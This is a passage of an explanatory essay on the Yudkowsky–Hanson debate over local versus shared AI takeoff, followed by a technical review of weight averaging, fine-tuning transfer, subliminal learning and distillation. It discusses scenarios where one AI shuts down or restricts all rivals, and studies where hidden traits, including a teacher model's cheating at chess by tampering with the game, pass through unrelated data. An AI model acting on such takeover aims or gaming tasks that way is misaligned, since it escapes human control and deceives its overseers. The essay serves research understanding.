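Hanson replied three days later with *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a temporary feature of a young field for a permanent one. He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a great variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. His examples of forms that lost out included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. The variety is greatest while people are only imagining a technology. Once they build it, they learn what works, and popular designs become harder to displace because many other products and users depend on them.

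Hanson thought a conference on general AI was a bad place to look for evidence. Visionaries naturally take incompatible approaches, and academics gain more from writing papers than from making their systems work with other people's. Commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He also thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat an established group whose members can build on one another's improvements.

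Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, notes that AI developers have settled on neural networks, and overwhelmingly on the transformer. It credits Hanson with the better forecasts about sharing learned content and algorithms, although some of its readers dispute its judgment about content.

Yet convergence helps some improvements spread more than others. If every company builds transformers, a better way of training transformers can be useful to all of them. Convergence does much less to help raw content spread. Yudkowsky's two AIs had the same source code and still stored the apple differently. A field can also settle on a bad standard. Yudkowsky reminded one of Hanson's readers that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national attempt to build advanced AI, had standardised on logic programming. Another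 reader pointed out that even when content is compatible, the buyer may be unable to check whether a clever adversary has hidden something harmful in it.

Following a standard also doesn't oblige a company to reveal its improvements. Two firms can sell phones that work on the same network while keeping their best engineering secret. Hanson had drawn this distinction himself in November, when he listed the factors that affect how far the best competitor in a market leads the rest. Information leaks reduce the lead because others copy the best, and shared standards help them understand and use what leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added "structure variance", meaning that competitors with more varied designs will differ more in their results. The two largely agreed about which factors matter but disagreed about how strong those factors would be.

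### Content and architecture

The day after *Shared AI Wins* appeared, Hanson wrote that the real point of disagreement was locality, which depended on the relative importance of content and architecture. In another post, *Wrapping Up*, he defined a system's content as its "small modular features" and its architecture as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if someone can add, remove or replace it without disturbing much else.

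An engineer would call the momentum rule a design-level improvement, because it changes how a network learns. But it takes up two lines and fits into almost any training program, so in Hanson's terms it looks more like content. His definitions also settle part of the dispute in advance, because a small modular feature is almost by definition one that another system could adopt. They don't establish how much of the progress in AI comes from such features.

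Hanson thought most of an AI's improvements to itself would spread. He imagined a large community of developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. Their AIs would improve mainly by accumulating content, at a rate that depended mostly on the content they already had. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead of the others.

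For one project to do so, he argued, it would need a long run of powerful architectural insights, each of which helped it find the next. Twenty insights that each made the system twice as effective would improve it by a factor of

2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

which he considered nowhere near enough. In another exchange, he explained what he was measuring. There are about ten billion people, so an AI that could take over the world would need something like ten billion times the capacity of one person. Starting from human level, that takes about 33 doublings, and Hanson expected the AI to start well below human level.

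This calculation treats ability as something that adds up across people, as economic output does. Yudkowsky denied that ability adds up this way. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. If a better mind can do things that no number of ordinary minds can do together, counting doublings may greatly overstate how many insights such a mind needs.

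Hanson made the case for gradual improvement again in 2010, with an analogy to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, largely because so many people wanted to be near the other people there. Anyone who could create the same attraction on empty land would make an enormous profit, but nobody has found a theory of cities that makes this possible. Cities work well mostly because people have got many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one all at once.

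This is a good reason to doubt that an AI will suddenly find a vastly better design. But it also casts some doubt on Hanson's view that improvements will spread, because the more the parts of a mind depend on one another, the fewer small modular features it can trade. Similarly, a city can copy another city's ticket machines much more easily than its street plan.

Yudkowsky's argument has a similar difficulty, because the insights he thought mattered most may be easy to copy. In a list of his positions from 11 December 2008, he said that intelligence was mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about deep insights. His model of such an insight was the Bayes net, a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others, so that a program can update its beliefs without considering every combination. But Bayes nets spread through papers and textbooks, and any competent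 programmer can now build one. Deep, general insights are often short enough to explain. If one AI gains a decisive lead from such an insight, it will probably be because its owner keeps the insight secret or because the AI exploits it before others have time to copy it. Incompatible designs would be more of an obstacle to copying many small adjustments than to copying a deep insight.

After the two debated in person in 2011, Hanson restated the issue in *Debating Yudkowsky* as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. He did not count the advantages of running on silicon or editing one's own code, since every competing team's AI would have them. He argued that, according to studies of innovation, most of its value comes from many small steps, and that experienced AI researchers usually see a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. He added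 that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

### Cyc as a test of shared content

Hanson had in mind Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, as an example of shareable content. Lenat began it in 1984, having concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained in *CYC* that large programs took a great deal of labour to build and were brittle when they met problems their builders hadn't foreseen. Lenat wanted to give programs enough ordinary knowledge to cope with such problems and eventually to learn for themselves.

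Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as a logical statement. "Bob works as an engineer" becomes something like

works-as(Bob, engineer),

and a separate program draws conclusions from millions of such statements. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc as a shared resource on which many programs could draw. It was thus an attempt to build just what Yudkowsky later said was missing, a database of content that anyone could plug into a new AI. It also avoided the apple problem, because its builders chose one language in advance instead of letting each AI develop its own.

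In *I Heart Cyc*, a December 2008 post, Hanson called Lenat's view reasonable. He accepted that other architectures might work better than Cyc's. But if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, he expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into their own formats, since no other source came close to it in size, scope and integration.

Yudkowsky considered almost all of this knowledge fake. He proposed a test, which is to replace every English name in a system with a meaningless symbol and see what the system can still do. The statement about Bob becomes

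g1(g2, g3),

which could as easily mean that Paris is the capital of France. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion, would play just as well after this treatment because its abilities never depended on English names. Cyc, he thought, would keep only a little simple mathematics, and the rest of its apparent knowledge came from the people who read the words. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a trainer could teach one to hold up the right signs in the right order, and that a chimpanzee's cognitive architecture is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc's.

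Hanson answered that the test was unfair to anything that uses language, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody replaced every word they spoke or heard with a new random symbol. This objection has some force. One unlabelled statement fits countless situations, but a very large set of statements fits far fewer, because each symbol must have a consistent meaning across all of them. But a program would need a way to connect the symbols with the world before it could use that consistency, and Cyc could neither see nor act.

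Cyc failed as a shared foundation for AI. Lenat (1995) believed the project would soon be able to support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for the following ten years. In 2011, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might not have enough content or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. By the time *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was written, the company behind Cyc was advertising 25 million axioms, but the most advanced AI systems didn't need to import any of them. The review gives this point to Yudkowsky without hesitation.

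But the failure is stronger evidence against handwritten logic as a common format than against the idea that an AI needs a great deal of content. Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI developers would have to find a way to inherit big chunks of "the vast human content heritage", and they have done so by training language models on an enormous amount of human writing. He was wrong about the method, because he had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and training a language model on text comes close to that. The main resource developers ended up sharing was text, and each of them trains its own models on it, much as Yudkowsky had expected.

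### China and the chimpanzees

Yudkowsky restated his position in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that is also in his book with Hanson. He asked why the country with the most knowledge hasn't pulled further and further ahead of the next, as it should if having knowledge makes it easier to gain more. The obvious explanation, he wrote, is that knowledge soon crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

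Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with the ancestors of humans by importing their useful genes, the way China imported knowledge. As Hanson had pointed out in 2008, such genes hardly cross between species. Yudkowsky thought that humans wouldn't have gotten far ahead if useful genes had been spreading to other primates, even though one improvement may have made the next more likely. The comparison suggests that an AI's lead depends on whether its improvements spread to others, as knowledge spread to China, or stay where they are made, as human genes did.

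The example of China is good evidence that knowledge and methods spread between similar minds, but it doesn't show whether design changes would spread between different ones. Chinese engineers had much the same kind of brain as the people whose textbooks, machines and training they imported, and they still had to learn a lot themselves to use them. Imported knowledge also explains only part of the growth, since a poorer country gains a lot from building its first modern factories and roads. And catching up at China's pace would be too slow to help a project whose rival took off within weeks. At growth rates of 8% and 3% a year, China's output takes about fifteen years to double relative to Australia's.

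The comparison with chimpanzees has a different weakness. Humans and chimpanzees didn't interbreed, and no chimpanzee could have studied a useful human gene and copied it, so human genes didn't reach chimpanzees. No similar barrier separates Alder from Birch, whose owners can read, copy and rewrite code. But a change to Alder's code might still fail in Birch, just as a gene for a better brain might not have worked in a chimpanzee without the other human genes it relied on.

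In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson disputes the account of human evolution and attributes human dominance to culture. Language let humans pass on insights more precisely, and their free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy earlier adopters or gain from working alongside them, but he thinks chimpanzees never had enough culture to do either with humans.

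If Hanson is right, humans didn't need a much better brain architecture to get ahead. But in his account, chimpanzees still stayed behind because they couldn't take in what humans knew, and that inability presumably had something to do with their brains. AIs that can read research papers and write programs don't have this problem, so when somebody can describe an improvement, their position is more like China's than the chimpanzees'.

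### Two extremes, and what Yudkowsky conceded

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* goes on to describe an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one. Each combines several conditions.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too diverse for AIs to trade much content or code | Similar enough for AIs to trade content, code and algorithms freely |
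| Projects | Few, and the leaders publish little | Very many, and they keep few innovations secret |
| Source of progress | A basic algorithm that no other project has takes one AI past k = 1 | Each AI gets most of its improvements from other AIs and from published research |
| Growth onto more hardware | The AI remains a single agent with coherent goals | Large AIs split into parts with their own goals |
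| Followers | A late surge turns a lead of seven days into an unbridgeable gap | Followers catch up by importing cheap knowledge |
| Outcome | One AI can shut down or restrict all its rivals | AIs trade a great deal, and nobody coordinates the whole |

In the global case, an AI shares its innovations because it gains more by selling them than by keeping them. Yudkowsky compared this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and can buy other books with the proceeds.

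Yudkowsky noted that these conditions need not occur together, and today they don't. The leading companies mostly build transformers, so they are near the global extreme on design. But there are only a few of them, and they keep many of their methods secret, as in the local extreme. Similar designs make it easier for a company to use a rival's algorithm, but the company still has to find out what the algorithm is.

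Yudkowsky still expected something closer to the local extreme. He was still impressed by how incompatible the various approaches to AI were, but he now respected Hanson's argument that this might change. He also cited computer chess, where progress sped up once programmers began to publish the source code of strong programs and others could borrow their algorithms. He wrote that this evidence and Hanson's argument had shifted him significantly towards thinking that a takeoff shared among many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

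Chess is a counterexample to a strong version of the 2008 argument, since improvements to code did pass between separately written programs. But conditions in chess favour sharing. The programs all do the same job, and most do it by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, so it is easy to see where an improvement to one would fit in another. Human programmers also did the copying, and they had months or years to do it.

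By 2013, Yudkowsky based his expectation mainly on high returns from reinvestment, and incompatible designs were only a secondary reason. High returns mean that an AI gains a great deal each time it uses its improved intelligence to improve itself again. He illustrated this with a case he considered too extreme to be plausible, in which one simple trick gives whoever finds it superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology five seconds later. The next project is very unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, so one AI wins even if every AI in the world could have used it.

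This is a stronger argument for a local takeoff than the apple, because it holds even if Birch could use Alder's improvements, provided Alder gains too much from them before Birch can copy them. Yudkowsky also thought that, in less extreme conditions, the outcome might depend on policy. A well-funded project with enough of a head start might dominate even if AIs would otherwise have shared the takeoff.

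But the argument depends on the assumption of high returns, which Hanson had already questioned in 2008. In most growing systems, he wrote, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A theorist who picks out two factors that reinforce each other and ignores everything that holds them back can easily derive growth without limit. A real takeoff would require the loop to be much stronger than all the effects that work against it, and Yudkowsky had not persuaded him that it would be.

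## Copying and averaging weights among models with a common origin

Yudkowsky's argument was about AIs from separate projects. Improvements are easiest to share between copies of a single AI. If Alder's owner runs Alder on a thousand machines, each machine holds the same file of weights. The owner can retrain one copy and send its new file to the other 999 machines, which then have every improvement from the training, including Alder's knack for spotting suspicious code, which it can't put into words.

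The copies can also learn different things at the same time and pool the results. Suppose K copies start with the same weights w and each trains on its own data. Copy number k ends up with the weights w + Δₖ, where Δₖ is a list of the changes its data produced, one for each weight. The owner averages the changes and gives every copy the result:

new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.

If one copy's data raise a weight by 0.4 and the other copy's data lower it by 0.2, averaging the changes raises that weight by 0.1 in both copies.

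Under the simple training rule described earlier, copies that average their weights after every training step learn exactly what one model would learn from all their data, provided each copy sees the same number of examples. Each copy's change is −η times the slope of the error on its own data, so the average change is −η times the average slope, which is the step the single model would take. If the copies train for many steps before averaging, they drift apart, and the result only approximates what one model would have learned. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand meets a certain kind of fault, the average contains only a thousandth of the change that copy made in response.

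Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, sees sharing weights as a basic advantage of digital machines over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he writes that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Sharing works because engineers build digital hardware to run the same model in the same way on any machine. This takes a lot of energy, but what the model has learned can outlast every machine it runs on.

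Hinton contrasts this with analog hardware that, like a brain, learns to use its own physical quirks. Such hardware could run on very little power, but what it learned would be useless on any other hardware and would be lost when it failed. He calls this kind of computation "mortal". A younger system can learn from an older one only by imitating what it does, and the abstract of his Cambridge lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) describes education as "a slow and painful process".

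Two people can't average what they have learned, partly because nobody can read out the strengths of their synapses. Even with a complete list of those strengths for each brain, nobody would know which synapse in one corresponds to which in the other. This matching problem also arises between digital networks that were trained separately.

### Networks that behave alike but cannot be averaged

A very small network shows the problem. Network A has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and applies the function relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit multiplies the two results by weights of its own and adds them. With hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), network A computes

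relu(x) − relu(−x).

The network returns its input. For an input of 3, the hidden units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For −2, they give 0 and 2, and the output is −2.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its hidden weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1). It computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is the same function. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by testing them, but their average is useless:

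| | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |
| Network B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average after reordering B's units | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |

This is Yudkowsky's apple problem in its smallest form. The two networks have the same architecture and have learned the same thing, but they store it in different hidden units. Swapping B's hidden units, along with their output weights, before averaging fixes this. Larger networks have many more possible orders. A layer of only ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes.

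Two models that start from the same trained weights don't have this problem at first, because each unit already has a function, which brief further training changes only slightly.

In 2023, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a method for realigning separately trained networks. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) that it looks for the order of one network's units that makes its weights as similar as possible to the other's. Reordering one layer affects the next, and finding the best order for all the layers together is too hard to do exactly. Git Re-Basin therefore reorders one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and it is not guaranteed to find the best match.

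Matching units is harder in transformers, because their attention layers consist of several "heads" that work in parallel. A method that pools all the units in a layer may mix units from different heads, and the reordered network then no longer computes the same function. Rinaldi and colleagues first match whole heads, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the units inside them, and then match units within each pair of heads.

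One study tested a new method for transferring weight changes between two image-recognition models that had the same architecture but had learned from different collections of images. The study trained the first model further on a particular task, recorded how every weight changed, and added those changes to the second model. On photographs of house numbers, the second model scored 46% before the transfer. Adding the changes directly lowered its score by 22 points. Reordering them first with Git Re-Basin raised the score by 0.8 points, and the new method raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, direct addition lowered the score by 7.6 points, while the new method raised it by 5.0.

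Realigning the units prevented the damage but passed on little of the skill. The first model scored well above 95% on both tasks after its own training, whereas the second reached only about 50% on house numbers and 54% on satellite images. Rinaldi and colleagues raised the gain on house numbers to 10.5 points by using ten labelled examples of each class to decide how strongly to apply the changes in each layer. The remaining gap is probably large because separately trained networks, unlike A and B, are not exact rearrangements of each other. Some units in one may have no counterpart in the other, so no reordering can align them.

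### Adding one version's training to another

Developers often face an easier version of this task. They have fine-tuned one version of a model, meaning that they have trained it further for some purpose, and then a new version comes out. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, asked whether the earlier fine-tuning could be reused. They worked mainly with Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, two open models from Meta with 8 billion weights each. Meta had released both as base models and as "Instruct" versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The method is plain subtraction and addition:

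new model = Llama 3.1 + (Llama 3.0 Instruct − Llama 3.0).

Lin and colleagues used no training data and did not reorder any units. They also tried it in the other direction, adding the newer version's fine-tuning to the older base model. The scores are percentages:

| | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Expert science (GPQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
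|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + changes from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + changes from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

Both base models became about as good at following instructions as their own Instruct versions. On harder maths, the changes from 3.0 took both to about 30%, while the changes from 3.1 took them to 44.7% and 50.3%. This suggests that most of the newer version's improvement came from fine-tuning, and that most of it could be moved to the older model. But Llama 3.1's general knowledge score fell slightly when it received the older changes, and Llama 3.0's science score stayed well below that of its own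 Instruct version.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on examples in three languages and added each set of weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its score on a multilingual test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, so adding the older model's changes did not help.

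The more serious failures came from OLMo 2, an open model with published snapshots from different points in its training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five of these snapshots on the same maths problems and added each one's weight changes to the others. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on school maths before any fine-tuning. Adding the changes from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last snapshot itself. Adding the changes from the earliest snapshot instead lowered the score to 19.6%.

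The earliest and latest snapshots come from the same model and share an architecture and starting weights, so a common origin is not enough for transfer to work if the models have since moved too far apart. Lin and colleagues found that transfer works best between models that are "linearly connected", meaning that any blend of their weights performs about as well as the models themselves. The snapshots fell roughly into two groups, with three from the main stage of training and two from a later stage that used more carefully chosen data. Transfers mostly helped within a group and mostly did harm between groups, although changes from the last main-stage snapshot improved both later ones.

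Even a transfer that lowered a model's score could be a good starting point for fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had dropped to 19.6%, it reached 78.6%, which was higher than the last snapshot scored when fine-tuned without the imported changes.

This lets an AI company pass improvements down a single line of models with little compute. If Alder's owner makes a new Alder by training the current one a little further, the owner may be able to add Alder's knack to it by simple arithmetic. If the new Alder starts from fresh random weights, that will probably fail, even if the architecture is unchanged. The method can't work on Birch, because Birch's network has a different shape and doesn't have a matching weight for each change.

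### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A common origin also matters when no weights are copied or averaged. Distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a preference from its teacher even though the training data had nothing to do with that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

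Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the animal instruction, on these examples and then asked it 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. When the teacher's animal was the wolf and the student kept Qwen's default instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the training settings.

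Cloud and colleagues found that the effect failed when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers did not contain an ordinary code for "wolf", which any capable student should have been able to learn. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original study, gives the example of a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that did not pass its preference for owls to a Qwen student.

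A model with two weights, p and q, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls is p, and the number it produces is p + q. Teacher and student both start with p = 0 and q = 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its p to 0.2, so it produces the number 0.2. When the student is trained to produce 0.2 as well, both its weights rise to 0.1, because they affect the number equally. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them.

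Another student has the same architecture but different starting weights, p = 0.5 and q = −0.1. Its output is 0.4, and the target is 0.2. Training lowers both weights by 0.1, so the same training from the same teacher moves this student's liking for owls in the wrong direction, from 0.5 to 0.4.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from the shared start by a small list of changes, Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

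Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T,

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes to each weight and add up the products:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The sum can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. So if the teacher's changes came from one small step that reduced its error on some task, the student's step will also reduce that error, or at least not increase it. To a first approximation, this holds for any input the student trains on. It doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because the difference between its outputs and the teacher's then comes mostly from those weights and not from what the teacher has learned. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for networks that use one set of outputs for the task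 and another for the imitation.

The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

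The pull towards the teacher's skill was very weak at each training step, but it was in the right direction on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that would have improved digit recognition, the students still learned to match the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is good evidence that the small, steady pull caused the transfer, at least in this setting.

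Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer in similar networks weakens once the teacher has moved too far from the shared start, much as OLMo 2's later snapshots could not use the earliest one's changes. They also found a case where, even with a common origin, the architecture greatly affected how much passed from one task to another. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student from the same starting point to imitate only the teacher's answers about handwritten digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a simple fully connected network, the student showed about 41% as much confusion as the teacher, and in a quantum neural network about 95%.

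### Skills as well as preferences

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills can pass between models in the same way as a liking for owls, using only models with the same base. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed any answers that mentioned counting or spelling and trained a student on 11,000 of the rest. In the best version of the experiment, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, while the teacher's was 95%. In a parallel experiment, students trained on an untrained teacher's answers didn't improve.

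That student already had some ability to count letters. To test an entirely new skill, Dubiński and colleagues generated a small random network and trained the teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs, and the student's explained 38%. A simple linear formula fitted to the real examples explained 27%, so the student had learned more than a linear pattern. But it learned this only when it could see the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or word pieces at each point. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

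If Alder is like these models, its skill at spotting suspicious code could partly spread to another version of Alder through routine reports on other subjects, without anyone intending it. Faults can spread the same way. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Student models trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

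The transfer is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for things such as particular colours, animals and cities, then checked how the students' preferences for related things changed. A teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of their tests, some other trait increased more than the one the teacher had. The effects can also reach beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences and then used it to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which drew the teacher's favourite animal more often than before.

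### Whether a shared start is necessary

Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens in language models and how much it depends on a common origin. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of it to one direction in the model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love cats adds roughly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values that pass between its layers. Training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's activity in a very similar way. When the researchers reset the student's activity along that direction, more than half of its new preference for cats disappeared.

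On their account, the shift makes the teacher talk about cats, which would be noticeable in any model's writing and which the filter removes. It also alters the teacher's choice of numbers in ways that depend on how that model is arranged, so the cat direction helps a student predict those numbers only if the student has the same arrangement. In line with this, steering vectors taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen teacher with the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that accidental features of the weights help to carry the signal.

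Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust enough to matter much. Like most of these studies, theirs used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits the addition's complexity. With Qwen's default instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the questions. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions used the name ChatGPT, as they had during training, but in only 1% when they used the name Qwen. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights, or when they used a plain training rule that doesn't adjust the step size for each weight.

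Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict both findings. They produced the effect in a small model called Pythia while training all its weights with the plain rule. More importantly, they found that preferences can pass between models that share neither their starting weights nor their architecture. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the share of students that beat every control, and how much the preference of a typical student in that group had increased:

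| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
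| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, although sharing them made a very large difference among the Pythia models. It mattered less among the OLMo models, where pairs with the same starting weights but different training texts did slightly worse than pairs with different starting weights and the same texts. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also made the students worse at ordinary language.

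Tang and colleagues found more consistent results when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and not just from numbers. Preferences then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest Pythia passed its preference to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. However, the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so they partly reveal the preference directly. When the researchers left the animal names out, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia to a larger one.

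When one model passed on a preference to another, the typical increase was 0.8 to 1.9 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights, and 2.5 points between a Pythia and an OLMo. If a shared architecture were the main requirement, the Pythia pairs should have done much better than the mixed pairs. The models differ in size, and the figures leave out the many students that didn't beat the controls, so the results don't show that a different architecture is better. But they also don't suggest that sharing one helps much once the starting weights differ. Yudkowsky was right that two AIs with the same source code can be unable to exchange what they have learned. But if a company has many copies of one model, the copies can exchange almost everything as long as they stay close to their common origin.

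## Passing learned knowledge between models of different design

Copies of one model can average their weight changes because every weight in one copy has a counterpart in the others. Alder's weights don't correspond to Birch's in this way. The two networks differ in the number and width of their layers, so many of Alder's weights have no place in Birch. The models also divide text into different tokens, which are the words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, that a language model reads and writes. For example, "sorting" might be one token for Alder but two for Birch, "sort" and "ing". To give Birch Alder's skill at spotting suspicious code, somebody must either train Birch on what Alder does or translate Alder's weights into Birch's arrangement.

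### Distillation

Distillation takes the first course. It works between any two designs because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the best-known version in 2015. A developer collects a set of inputs, runs the teacher on each one and records the probability it gives to every possible answer. The student then processes the same inputs, and a training program measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives the answers probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the student gives them q₁ to qₙ, the loss is

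L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + pₙ ln qₙ).

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, by the same rule as in any other training.

Suppose Alder and Birch each examine a line of code and decide whether it contains an overflow (a number too big for the space reserved for it), contains an off-by-one error, or is harmless:

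| | Overflow | Off-by-one error | Harmless | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (teacher) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | |
| Birch before training | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.09 |
| Birch after one step | 0.523 | 0.204 | 0.273 | 0.92 |

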